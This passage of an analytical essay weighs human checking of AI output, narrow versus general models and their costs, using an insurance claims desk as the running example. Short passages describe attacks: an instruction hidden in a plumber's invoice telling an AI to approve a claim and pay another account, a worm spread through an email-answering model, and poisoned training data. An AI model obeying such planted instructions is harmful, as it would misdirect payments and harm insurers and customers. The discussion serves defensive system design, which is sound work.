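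An insurer that wants to stop checking must first show that the tool's error rate is below the threshold. To show this with 95% confidence for a threshold of 0.85%, someone has to check 352 drafts in a row and find them all correct. This covers only one kind of task, so an insurer with five different steps would need a separate run for each. Full checking can therefore be worthwhile for a time, even if the insurer expects to drop it later.

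### What else the handler could be doing

Time the handler spends on one check can't be spent on other parts of the claim. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this problem in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for the rest.

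Suppose a claims handler has four minutes for two tasks on a claim, and both must be done correctly. Each task has an 80% chance of success with two minutes' work and a 95% chance with four. If the handler does both, the chance of getting the claim right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If an AI does the first task and succeeds only 75% of the time, the handler can spend all four minutes on the second, and the chance rises to 0.75 × 0.95 = 71%. The claim as a whole is more likely to be right even though the AI is worse than the handler at its task. One of Gans and Goldfarb's main points is that comparing people and machines one task at a time can give the wrong answer about what to automate.

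The same reasoning applies to checks. If the handler uses two of the four minutes to check the AI's task, only two remain for the other task. A check that catches and corrects 60% of the AI's errors raises the first task to 90%, and the overall result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, slightly better than not checking. A check that corrects a third of the errors gives 67%, which is worse than not checking. These success rates are invented, but the concern is realistic because physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues caught about a third of the errors. The concern matters less if the insurer can hire more handlers.

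Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, even when machines improve gradually. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Workers can also gain from partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable when the other tasks are done well.

### Whether the handler wants to check

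The burden of a check also depends on who bears it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and accept the result unchecked. The worker chooses what is best for them, while the institution cares about its own gains and losses.

Workers in the model switch abruptly between these three ways of working. A small change in a worker's skill at checking, or in how good the AI is, can take them from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it. This can happen simply because workers weigh their own effort against their own reward, even if they are neither biased nor lazy.

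Lijo's threshold shows how a claims handler's interests can conflict with the insurer's. Suppose that checking a claim for errors takes one minute, and that missing an error creates 100 more minutes of work for the insurer than fixing it would. The insurer wants a check whenever the tool's error rate is above 1%. If the handler does only 10 of those minutes of work, because colleagues deal with complaints, the handler's own threshold is 10%. If the tool is wrong on 5% of claims, the insurer wants every claim checked, but a handler who considers only their own time has no reason to check any.

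Huang and colleagues show that better AI can lower the quality of work, because people who are poor at checking are tempted to hand over tasks they used to do well themselves. Quality can also fall when someone gets better at checking, if they improve enough to start delegating but not enough to catch most of the errors. In the model, rewarding people for checks that the institution can observe makes careful delegation more common. An insurer, for example, could base part of its claims handlers' pay on the planted errors they catch.

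The researchers illustrate the model with one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time but got 15 cases completely right (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) without it. The AI alone got 14 right (36.8%). From these figures, the researchers infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, even though checking took up most of the time spent on each case. That estimate depends on the one-case difference between the clinician's score with the AI and the AI's score alone. The researchers present the example as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the model.

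### Review in a software company

Software firms have the best records of how much work review takes, because their tools log every change and approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

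The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. People wrote review comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

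The company would have had to find many more reviewers or slow down its developers to keep its old standard. Instead, it let AI review take over part of the work. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

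This is one company, with unlimited access to AI tools and a public target to meet, so other firms may have chosen differently. Its experience doesn't show that human review was worthless, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But it does count against the strongest form of the premise, since the firm greatly reduced human checking without an immediate increase in the failures it could measure.

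AI-written changes also took longer to get through review than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size, though some of that delay may be waiting rather than work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a more direct measure by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers blamed the volume, size and quality of AI-assisted changes for a heavier review burden, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped checks. As the number of checks rises, each one may therefore take longer and catch a smaller share of errors, but the formulas hold both the time and the catch rate constant.

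The formulas also leave out the cost of AI attempts. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is still small compared with a developer's salary, but a company that discards many complete drafts still has to pay for them.

### Review and redo in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside software by testing AI on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks in the public part of the test.

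The researchers then estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. The expert reviews a long piece of work only after the AI finishes it, asks for another attempt if it isn't good enough, and does the work personally if no attempt succeeds.

Lijo reports that the estimate is based on an average of 404 minutes for an expert to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. With GPT-5, the expert finished between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast as without AI. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent reviewing and repairing the AI's work.

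The range of 1.12 to 1.39 follows from simple arithmetic if a model's work passes 37.5% of the time. An expert who takes over after one failed attempt needs 109 + 0.625 × 404 = 361.5 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. An expert who keeps asking until an attempt passes needs an average of 109 / 0.375 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. The second calculation uses the t/q formula from Demirer and colleagues.

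These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones should pass more often. At a pass rate of 80%, an expert who takes over after one failure would work about 2.1 times as fast as without AI, and at 95%, about 3.1 times as fast. If review still took 109 minutes, even a model that never failed couldn't raise the speedup much above 3.5 times. As models improve, review therefore takes up a growing share of the remaining time, and the insurer has more to gain from faster review than from a more accurate tool.

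GDPval measured only reviews of finished work. An expert who checked the same seven-hour task in ten parts might have needed more than 109 minutes in total, or might have caught a wrong assumption early and avoided a complete second attempt. An insurer could settle this for its own claims by having handlers check some files at every step and others only at the end, recording the time for each, and auditing both sets for remaining errors.

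## What a narrow scope adds

A handler can check a result quickly only if they know what a right answer looks like, and an insurer can decide whether the check is worth its cost only if it knows how often the tool is wrong. According to the fifth premise, a narrow scope helps with both. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the fullest case for this, drawing on research into attacks on AI, software engineering, economics and the sociology of work. They also reply to objections based on statistics, the economics of firms, and the harm that narrow jobs do to workers.

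### Specifying the task

Someone can write down the correct answer to step 2 of the burst-pipe claim, a loss date of 3 August, before the tool runs. They can't do this for the claim as a whole, because two competent handlers might value the same carpet differently.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to state exactly what each component does well and what it cannot do safely. They illustrate the benefit with SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

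Nobody can prove a trained model correct in the way that programmers can sometimes prove ordinary code correct. But a narrow task lets them put simple checks around the model. They can reject a date of loss that falls after the date of the claim, or a policy number with a digit missing. (The wrong date of 8 March would pass the first of these.)

The main objection, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept, is that many useful tasks are hard to specify. Some may be too complex to describe formally in fewer than a million lines of code. For others, such as moderating content on a social network, people disagree about the right answer. Where people disagree, El-Mhamdi and colleagues would specify who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws. They cite WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity shared the decision about who should receive donated food. An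 insurer could also write down who settles a disputed refusal. That would make the decision fairer, but the tool's error rate still couldn't be measured, because there would be no agreed answer to compare its output with.

### Measuring the error rate

A narrow tool also needs fewer tests. If an insurer checks 1,000 drafts of one kind and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the tool is wrong on fewer than 0.3% of such drafts. If the 1,000 drafts instead cover 50 kinds of task, with 20 of each, and the insurer finds no errors in one kind, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate for that kind is below about 14%.

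However, either figure holds only for inputs like those in the test. A storm might bring in hundreds of invoices from contractors whose forms are new to the tool, and a tool that fits one set of circumstances too closely may work badly in any other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss this danger under the name hypertelia, a term from biology for an organ so overgrown that it hinders the animal, such as a deer's oversized antlers. An insurer therefore has to keep sampling the tool's work after it goes into use and watch for changes in the invoices it receives.

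### Limiting the damage

Security engineers try to give each component only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say a model in use should typically receive its input and enough computing power, with no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard.

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a plumber's invoice for the AI to approve the claim and pay a different account. An agent with access to the payment system could send the money, while an extraction tool could at worst return six wrong fields.

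Limited access doesn't make the output safe, though. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that attackers can spread a worm through a language model that only replies to emails. On the claims desk, the extraction tool can't refuse a claim, but its wrong date still leads to a refusal. Least privilege reduces the ways a tool can do harm, but someone still has to check its output.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that large models are easier to attack. One reason is poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to the training data. The usual defence is to remove examples that look unlike the rest, but in a model with very many parameters even genuine examples look unlike one another, so the false ones can go undetected. General models also learn from huge, mixed collections of web pages, where sensitive or malicious material is harder to find. And a model that accepts longer inputs gives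 an attacker more room to write prompts that get it to break its rules.

These are good reasons to prefer a small model with carefully chosen training data, but they don't quite fit the paper's definition of a specialised system, which ignores size. A huge recommendation system can be specialised and still have most of the same weaknesses.

### The division of labour

A small model needs less computing power for each answer, which can make it cheaper to run. The economic argument for specialisation is much older than AI. Adam Smith described a pin factory that produced far more by dividing its work into 18 operations. He added that dividing the work is profitable only if the market is big enough to absorb the extra output.

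The same limit applies to a small model. If one costs £60,000 to build and maintain and saves 2p per document compared with a general model, it pays for itself after 3 million documents. A large motor insurer might process that many, but a firm that insures racehorses would not.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which a less capable agent can help a more capable one by doing the tasks it is least bad at. This works because the more capable agent has limited time. A handler's time is limited, but an insurer can run as many copies of a general model as it is willing to pay for, so the argument depends on the price of each answer.

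Firms sometimes have good reasons not to divide work among specialists. Contracts are expensive when neither buyer nor supplier can say exactly what the supplier must deliver, so the buyer may prefer to do everything itself. Products can also be worth more together, as with Microsoft's office suite. An insurer that bought five tools from five vendors would have five contracts to manage, and might face a dispute over which vendor caused a wrong refusal.

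El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that integration concentrates market power and spreads failures. They cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which compromised US institutions and may have endangered all of the company's cloud customers. This is a strong argument for a regulator, but an insurer that wants one supplier and one bill has less reason to care. El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant that generality may serve the interests of whoever owns the system.

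The objection about workers is that doing one tiny task all day makes people bored and unwell. The French sociologist Georges Friedmann called this "work in crumbs". El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that we have no moral duty to protect algorithms from boredom. That is a fair reply for the tools, but the proposal also divides the handler's job. Someone who checks 200 small outputs a day against their sources is doing very fragmented work, and the evidence on attention suggests they will do it badly.

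### Stein's paradox

The statistical objection is that models learn better from varied data than from data about one task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more quantities from separate samples, there is a way of combining all the samples that gives a smaller total squared error, on average, than estimating each quantity from its own sample. This is true whatever the real values are, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. (The standard proof assumes that the samples have bell-shaped errors of known size.)

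Suppose an insurer wants to know the average cost of replacing a square metre of five kinds of floor. It has a few invoices for each kind, and each sample average has a standard error of £10. The pooled method moves every sample average part of the way towards the average of all five, which is £100. Each one keeps this share of its distance from £100:

1 − (5 − 3) × 10² / S

S is the sum of the squared distances, here 1,000, so the share is 0.8 and every estimate moves a fifth of the way.

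| Floor | True cost | Own sample | Pooled estimate | Squared error, own sample | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | £90 | £80 | £84 | 100 | 36 |
| Vinyl | £100 | £90 | £92 | 100 | 64 |
| Laminate | £95 | £100 | £100 | 25 | 25 |
| Tile | £100 | £110 | £108 | 100 | 64 |
| Parquet | £125 | £120 | £116 | 25 | 81 |
| Total | | | | 350 | 270 |

The costs are invented, but the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice. If all five floors really cost the same, pooling would cut the expected total from 500 to 300. The gain shrinks as the true costs move apart, but it never becomes a loss. (This version needs at least four quantities. With three, the estimates move towards a figure that the insurer picks in advance.)

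However, the guarantee covers only the total. The parquet estimate in the table gets worse, which matters to an insurer whose customers mostly own old houses with parquet floors.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make two replies. The first is that the paradox leaves out computing resources. Learning from everything may take far more of them than learning from one subject, and scientists, who face the same choice, have organised themselves into specialised fields.

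They also reply that pooling assumes all the data are safe to learn from. Recommendation systems, for example, predict what one user will like from the behaviour of similar users, which has given fake accounts enormous influence over what real people see. But how far bad data spreads depends on the method. The formula used here pools less when the samples lie further apart, so if false invoices raised the tile sample from £110 to £160, the other four pooled estimates would move by £3.50 at most. Large language models come with no comparable guarantee that the effect of bad data will be limited.

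A simpler answer follows from the paper's definition. Stein's paradox concerns the data a system learns from, not the tasks it offers, which define its scope. A tool that only extracts dates can run on a model that has learned from the whole web.

### Wide ability from bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used translation to make a similar point. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still to take in one text and return another. Each job ends when the translation is finished, and the task does not require the system to make plans of its own.

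Drexler used examples like this to build a model of advanced AI that he called comprehensive AI services. In his model, wide ability comes from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single agent with goals, which is how people had usually imagined a very capable AI. One of the services is developing new services. If a client needs something that no existing service does, development systems interpret the request, suggest a design, build it, test it and monitor it in use. The finished product doesn't have to contain the machinery that built it. Because the product is stable and has a specific purpose, its developers can test it extensively before release.

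Drexler concluded that a single self-improving agent would add little of value. But something has to decide which services to call and what to pass between them. He includes services that coordinate others, but a coordinator for a whole insurance claim has a wide task, even if every service it calls is narrow. In the burst-pipe example, testing the policy check alone would not show why the claim went wrong.

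Drexler reconsidered his account after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single kind of model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his account fitted the way people used AI, since developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions. General ability had made specialised services easier to build. But he accepted that language models had weakened his argument that a single system with such wide abilities would be too complicated to build. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought.

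Claude Code looks more like the general agent Drexler thought would add little. His model therefore works better as advice on how to arrange AI systems than as a prediction of what people would buy.

### Tools that inform an expert

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give a different reason for wanting AI tools that help with particular kinds of work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they argue that a tool that helps an expert can be useful even if it is much less reliable than a tool meant to replace a person, which must be nearly flawless almost all the time. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor make a better diagnosis, though it can't make the diagnosis itself.

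One example is an assistant that Schneider Electric built on a language model. An electrician sends it pictures of faulty equipment, and it compares them with a database of machines and past problems, most of them documented by experienced electricians. It then suggests what to try. It also drafts maintenance reports, which engineers correct. The average time to complete a report has reportedly halved, though that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

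Another example is a search tool at the US patent office. When an examiner marks a document as relevant, the tool finds similar ones, including some that describe the same idea in different words. Before the tool, examiners sometimes spent a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application.

The comparison with a stethoscope suits the patent tool better than the electrician's assistant. The patent tool supplies evidence, and the examiner can read each document and dismiss the irrelevant ones, though a relevant document the tool missed is much harder to notice. The electrician's assistant recommends what to do, and the mammogram experiment showed that experts often accept wrong recommendations. An insurer that follows this argument might build a tool that finds every date in a file and shows where each one appears, leaving the handler to decide which is the date of loss.

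A narrow tool doesn't necessarily help experts. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an aircraft maintenance system that tells untrained workers which screw to turn. The system does a single job, but its purpose is to make the mechanic's expertise unnecessary. They call a technology pro-worker only if it makes human skill more valuable, and they think only technologies that create new kinds of expert task clearly do that.

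They give two main reasons why markets may supply too few such tools. Leading firms expect to earn more by automating expertise than by making it more valuable, and many AI researchers treat a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their field's highest goal. They add that a field that has invested in automation tends to continue with it. Their remedies include changes to the tax code, stronger competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise.

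The version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper published by Brookings says that these failures lead to systematic underinvestment, while the working paper's abstract says only that they may. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that the paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. The paper's examples give him some support. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant for cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers, and guess that the technology is much the same. They say the difference lies in the employer's intention. A buyer or a regulator would find that hard to verify.

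### Scope and oversight in law

Medical device law already works largely by scope. A manufacturer states what a device is for, and regulators judge the evidence for that use. IDx-DR, for example, is authorised to screen for eye disease caused by diabetes, but not for other conditions that might appear in the same photograph. A stated use gives the manufacturer a clear target for its tests and lets a clinic see when it is going beyond the evidence. This approach suits general models poorly, because no trial could cover everything people might ask them.

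The European Union's AI Act also sets rules according to a system's purpose. It applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

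For most systems, Article 14 doesn't specify how often a person must check them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Compliance also wouldn't show that the oversight worked, which was Green's criticism of such rules. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the burst-pipe desk, because the only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

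The requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems with a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
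| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones, and they blame this on lobbying by large AI companies. They compare it to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye.

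The complaint has some merit, because the rules depend on a system's stated purpose. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is plainly high-risk, while a chatbot that can rank them just as easily may have no such stated purpose. The 2026 amendment keeps this approach. Under it, for instance, an AI system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

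But the comparison with doctors leaves out part of the law. The Act has separate rules for the makers of general models, and a company that turns one of those models into a recruitment system itself takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The burden therefore falls on whoever gives the model a risky purpose. The main gap is informal use, such as a manager pasting 50 CVs into a chatbot without telling anyone.

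### What a restricted general model can do

Suppose an insurer puts a general model inside its extraction tool. The model receives one invoice at a time and has no tools or memory of earlier claims, and the surrounding software accepts only six fields from it, in a fixed format. The handler's check stays the same. The insurer can run the same 1,000 tests on the same kinds of invoice, and an instruction hidden in an invoice still can't reach the payment system.

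Most of the benefits of narrow scope therefore come from restricting the system's inputs, outputs and access, which doesn't require a specialised model. But the restrictions must be enforced outside the model. If a model is only told to extract six fields from an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice might override that. Software that discards everything except the six fields blocks any other output, although a fraudster might still get a false date through it.

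A specialised model has clearer advantages in running costs, when there are enough documents to process, and in control over the training data. An insurer that trains a small model on its own past claims knows what the model has learned from. It can also run the model on its own computers and keep customers' documents in-house, although it could do the same with a general model that anyone can download.

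Similarly, an insurer that holds its own copy of a model, specialised or general, can keep it unchanged until it decides to replace it. If the insurer rents a general model over the internet, the vendor may withdraw the version that passed the tests, and the insurer then has to check another 1,000 drafts to learn the new version's error rate.

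## Whether general models overtake specialised ones

The first main objection to the proposal is that a model trained for one task will eventually do it worse than the latest general model, so training it wastes money. An insurer that puts a general model inside its extraction tool has already accepted part of this objection. The objection applies to the model inside the tool, not to the tool's narrow scope.

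### Why general models might win

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, simpler methods that could use far more computation eventually did better than programs built on researchers' own understanding of a subject. Building in that understanding helped for a while and then stopped helping. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat the supply as fixed turn to human knowledge, and the parts they build by hand then make it harder to use extra computation.

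Sutton's lesson is about general methods, though people sometimes cite it as if it were about general models. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. Econlib cites AlphaZero as evidence for Sutton, because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy. The same method worked for both games, but each trained network played only one. An insurer could follow Sutton's advice by training a small network on a million old invoices, without writing rules for where the date appears. Sutton's argument is therefore a reason to avoid hand-written rules, but not a reason to prefer either a network trained only on invoices or one trained on all kinds of data.

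The argument from transfer favours general models, because skills learned on one task can help with another. In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Miessler (2026) argues from practice that people with wider experience are better at seemingly narrow jobs, such as sorting emails or searching a network for intruders, and he expects the same of models. He predicts that firms will use general models, which will keep getting cheaper, and supply the details specific to a task with each request. On the claims desk, a model that has learned about British dates, plumbers and leap years can use more information to interpret "03/08" than one that has learned only the layout of a form.

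The remaining argument is about sharing costs. A developer can train one large language model on a broad mix of data, known as a foundation model, and then adapt it to each task at a small fraction of the cost. This makes it look wasteful to train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, as Drexler's collection of services can suggest. Suppose a capable model costs $200 million to train and $1 million to adapt. Twenty separate models would cost $4 billion, while one shared model with 20 adaptations would cost $220 million. Once the shared model exists, a twenty-first task would cost only another $1 million, so automation could spread quickly. However, few companies could afford to build that model, and a flaw in it could reappear in everything other firms make from it.

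Specialising still makes sense when the cost is shared. A large general model costs more to run per answer than a small one, so a developer who has adapted one to a simple task has good reason to shrink it as far as the task allows. Many of today's specialised models began as general models that developers trained further on one subject or task.

### Finance and programming contests

In 2023, BloombergGPT seemed to show what training on a subject could achieve. It had 50 billion parameters, had learned from a mixture of financial and general text, and beat earlier models on financial tasks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4 and of smaller models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The table gives scores out of 100.

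| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judge the tone of news and short posts on particular topics | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Answer a series of questions about financial figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Say how two names in a company filing are related | Not tested | 47 | 56 |

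GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks that both attempted. Li and colleagues think GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. But the small models beat GPT-4 on the last three tasks. GPT-4 trailed by 26 points on finding names in agreements, which is the closest of the three to extracting facts from a claim.

That small model's lead depended on its training examples. It scored 83 after learning from financial agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17 after learning from general text. So in 2023, training on a whole subject did little to keep a specialised model ahead of a stronger general one, while training on one well-defined task helped much more, provided that the inputs stayed the same.

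OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a specialised system that lost its lead to a later general model. OpenAI built the system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The company trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming, and engineers designed a procedure for the contest. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

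The system scored 213 points out of 600, about average for the contestants. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points, so the engineers' selection procedure added 57. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, without that procedure. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. During training, o3 had developed part of the procedure on its own. On difficult problems, it often wrote a slow, simple program that was likely to be right and compared its outputs with those of a faster one.

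OpenAI also estimated each system's rating on Codeforces, a website that ranks competitive programmers. Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points, from 1673 for o1 to 2214 for o1-ioi. The newer general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher, at 2724. However, o3 had much more training, and OpenAI didn't report how much the engineers' procedure would have raised its rating.

Such procedures can still help a weaker model a great deal. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a specialised pipeline for the same olympiad. Further training raised one model's score from 130 to 291, and five rounds of refining its solutions raised it to 468, above the 2025 gold-medal mark of 438.3.

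### Comparisons in education, science and medicine

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two education models on four kinds of ability that matter in schools. In the table, "educational judgement" means choosing the best response to a classroom situation and writing material such as feedback for a pupil. Scores are out of 100.

| | General ability | Safety | Basic teaching | Educational judgement | Overall |
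|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general models | 83.2–93.4 | 70.2–89.7 | 79.2–94.6 | 69.5–75.3 | 81.7–83.7 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 | 76.4 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 77.0 |

The education models beat two of the seven general models at basic teaching, though that part of the test had only 45 items. They came last in educational judgement. Safe-InnoSpark, which had extra safety training, refused 99.7% of the requests that a school's model should refuse, more than any other model. The extra training seems to have achieved its narrow aim, but Safe-InnoSpark scored about six points lower than InnoSpark on general ability.

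Jiang and colleagues say that general models caught up with the education models within months, through ordinary updates. This is partly because InnoSpark, an education model, dates from 2025 and most of its competitors were newer. Three of the researchers had worked on InnoSpark, so they had no obvious interest in making it look bad.

The gap was wider in science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence, such as spectra and microscope images, in chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, compared with 29.0% for the best science model.

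The four science models all belong to one family, called Intern, so the result may reflect that family as much as specialisation. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general ones, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. Their analysis of errors suggests why scientific training might not help much. Misreading fine detail in an image was the most common cause, accounting for about a third of a typical model's errors. The second most common was letting familiar science override what the image showed. More scientific training wouldn't obviously fix the first problem, and it might make the second worse.

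*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 12 questions about each of 20 photographs of patients' wounds. A panel of wound-care experts set the correct answers.

| Model | Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General | 72.5% |
| Claude | General | 62.1% |
| HuluMed | Medical | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 33.8% |
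| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 25.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 17.5% |

ChatGPT and Claude are almost certainly far larger than the other four models, so the top of the table is hard to interpret. Among the smaller models, one medical model beat the general Gemma 3, but the two MedGemma models, which Google made from Gemma 3, did worse than the original.

The scoring also distorts these results, because hedged answers counted as wrong. Claude lost marks for hedging even when it had identified the right treatment. MedGemma 27B scored lower than guessing would have. Five of the questions had yes-or-no answers and two more had three options, so guessing on those seven and getting the other five wrong would have scored about 26%. MedGemma often failed to give a direct answer, so its score is a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

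Comparing models from the same family removes some of these problems. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 12 sets of medical images and questions, mostly comparing general models with medical models of similar size from the same family. Without further training, the medical models led by about 7 percentage points at answering questions about images. They also led by 4 points at diagnosis, but that difference could have been due to chance.

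The researchers then adapted the general models to each task. For diagnosis, they left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. This put the general models 18 points ahead of the unadapted medical ones. On one collection of chest X-rays, the general models' average diagnostic score rose from 50.4, about what guessing would achieve, to 84.5, close to the best medical model's. For question answering, the researchers trained the general models further, which put them 9 points ahead of the unadapted medical ones.

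Adaptation took little computing power, but it could take a lot of labelled data. The chest X-ray collection had 223,414 training images. On a collection of retinal photographs, however, 364 training images were enough for the adapted general models to average 77.9, above the 75.9 scored by the best unadapted medical model.

This test was uneven because only the general models had been trained on the task's own data. Zhong and colleagues trained both groups on such data only for unfamiliar kinds of image. There, the general models led by 5 or 6 points, though the smaller lead, in diagnosis, could be chance. A general model trained for a task also becomes a specialised model. The results therefore favour training a general model directly on the exact task over first training it on a whole subject, which is very expensive. This agrees with Li and colleagues' findings in finance.

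Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with a copy that other researchers had trained further on medical text, so size can't explain the differences in their results. The original scored 76.1% at choosing the right definition of a medical term and the medical copy scored 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. The original also scored higher at recognising whether a word was medical jargon, by 58.8% to 53.1%. The medical copy was more confident when it was wrong, and it tended to treat ordinary words in patients' notes as technical terms. The study compared only one pair of fairly old models, but it shows that training on a subject can fail to help even with that subject's vocabulary.

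### Where specialised models still lead

Some specialised systems do work that hardly anyone would give to a language model. The best chess programs play far better than any person and can run on a laptop. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on protein shapes that laboratories had worked out by experiment, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Newer weather models learn from decades of temperature, pressure and wind records. These systems fit Sutton's lesson well, since they get much of their ability from computation. They are weak evidence about whether specialised models would outperform general ones on the same task, because people rarely ask a language model to forecast wind from raw measurements. A general agent can also run one of these systems when it needs an answer.

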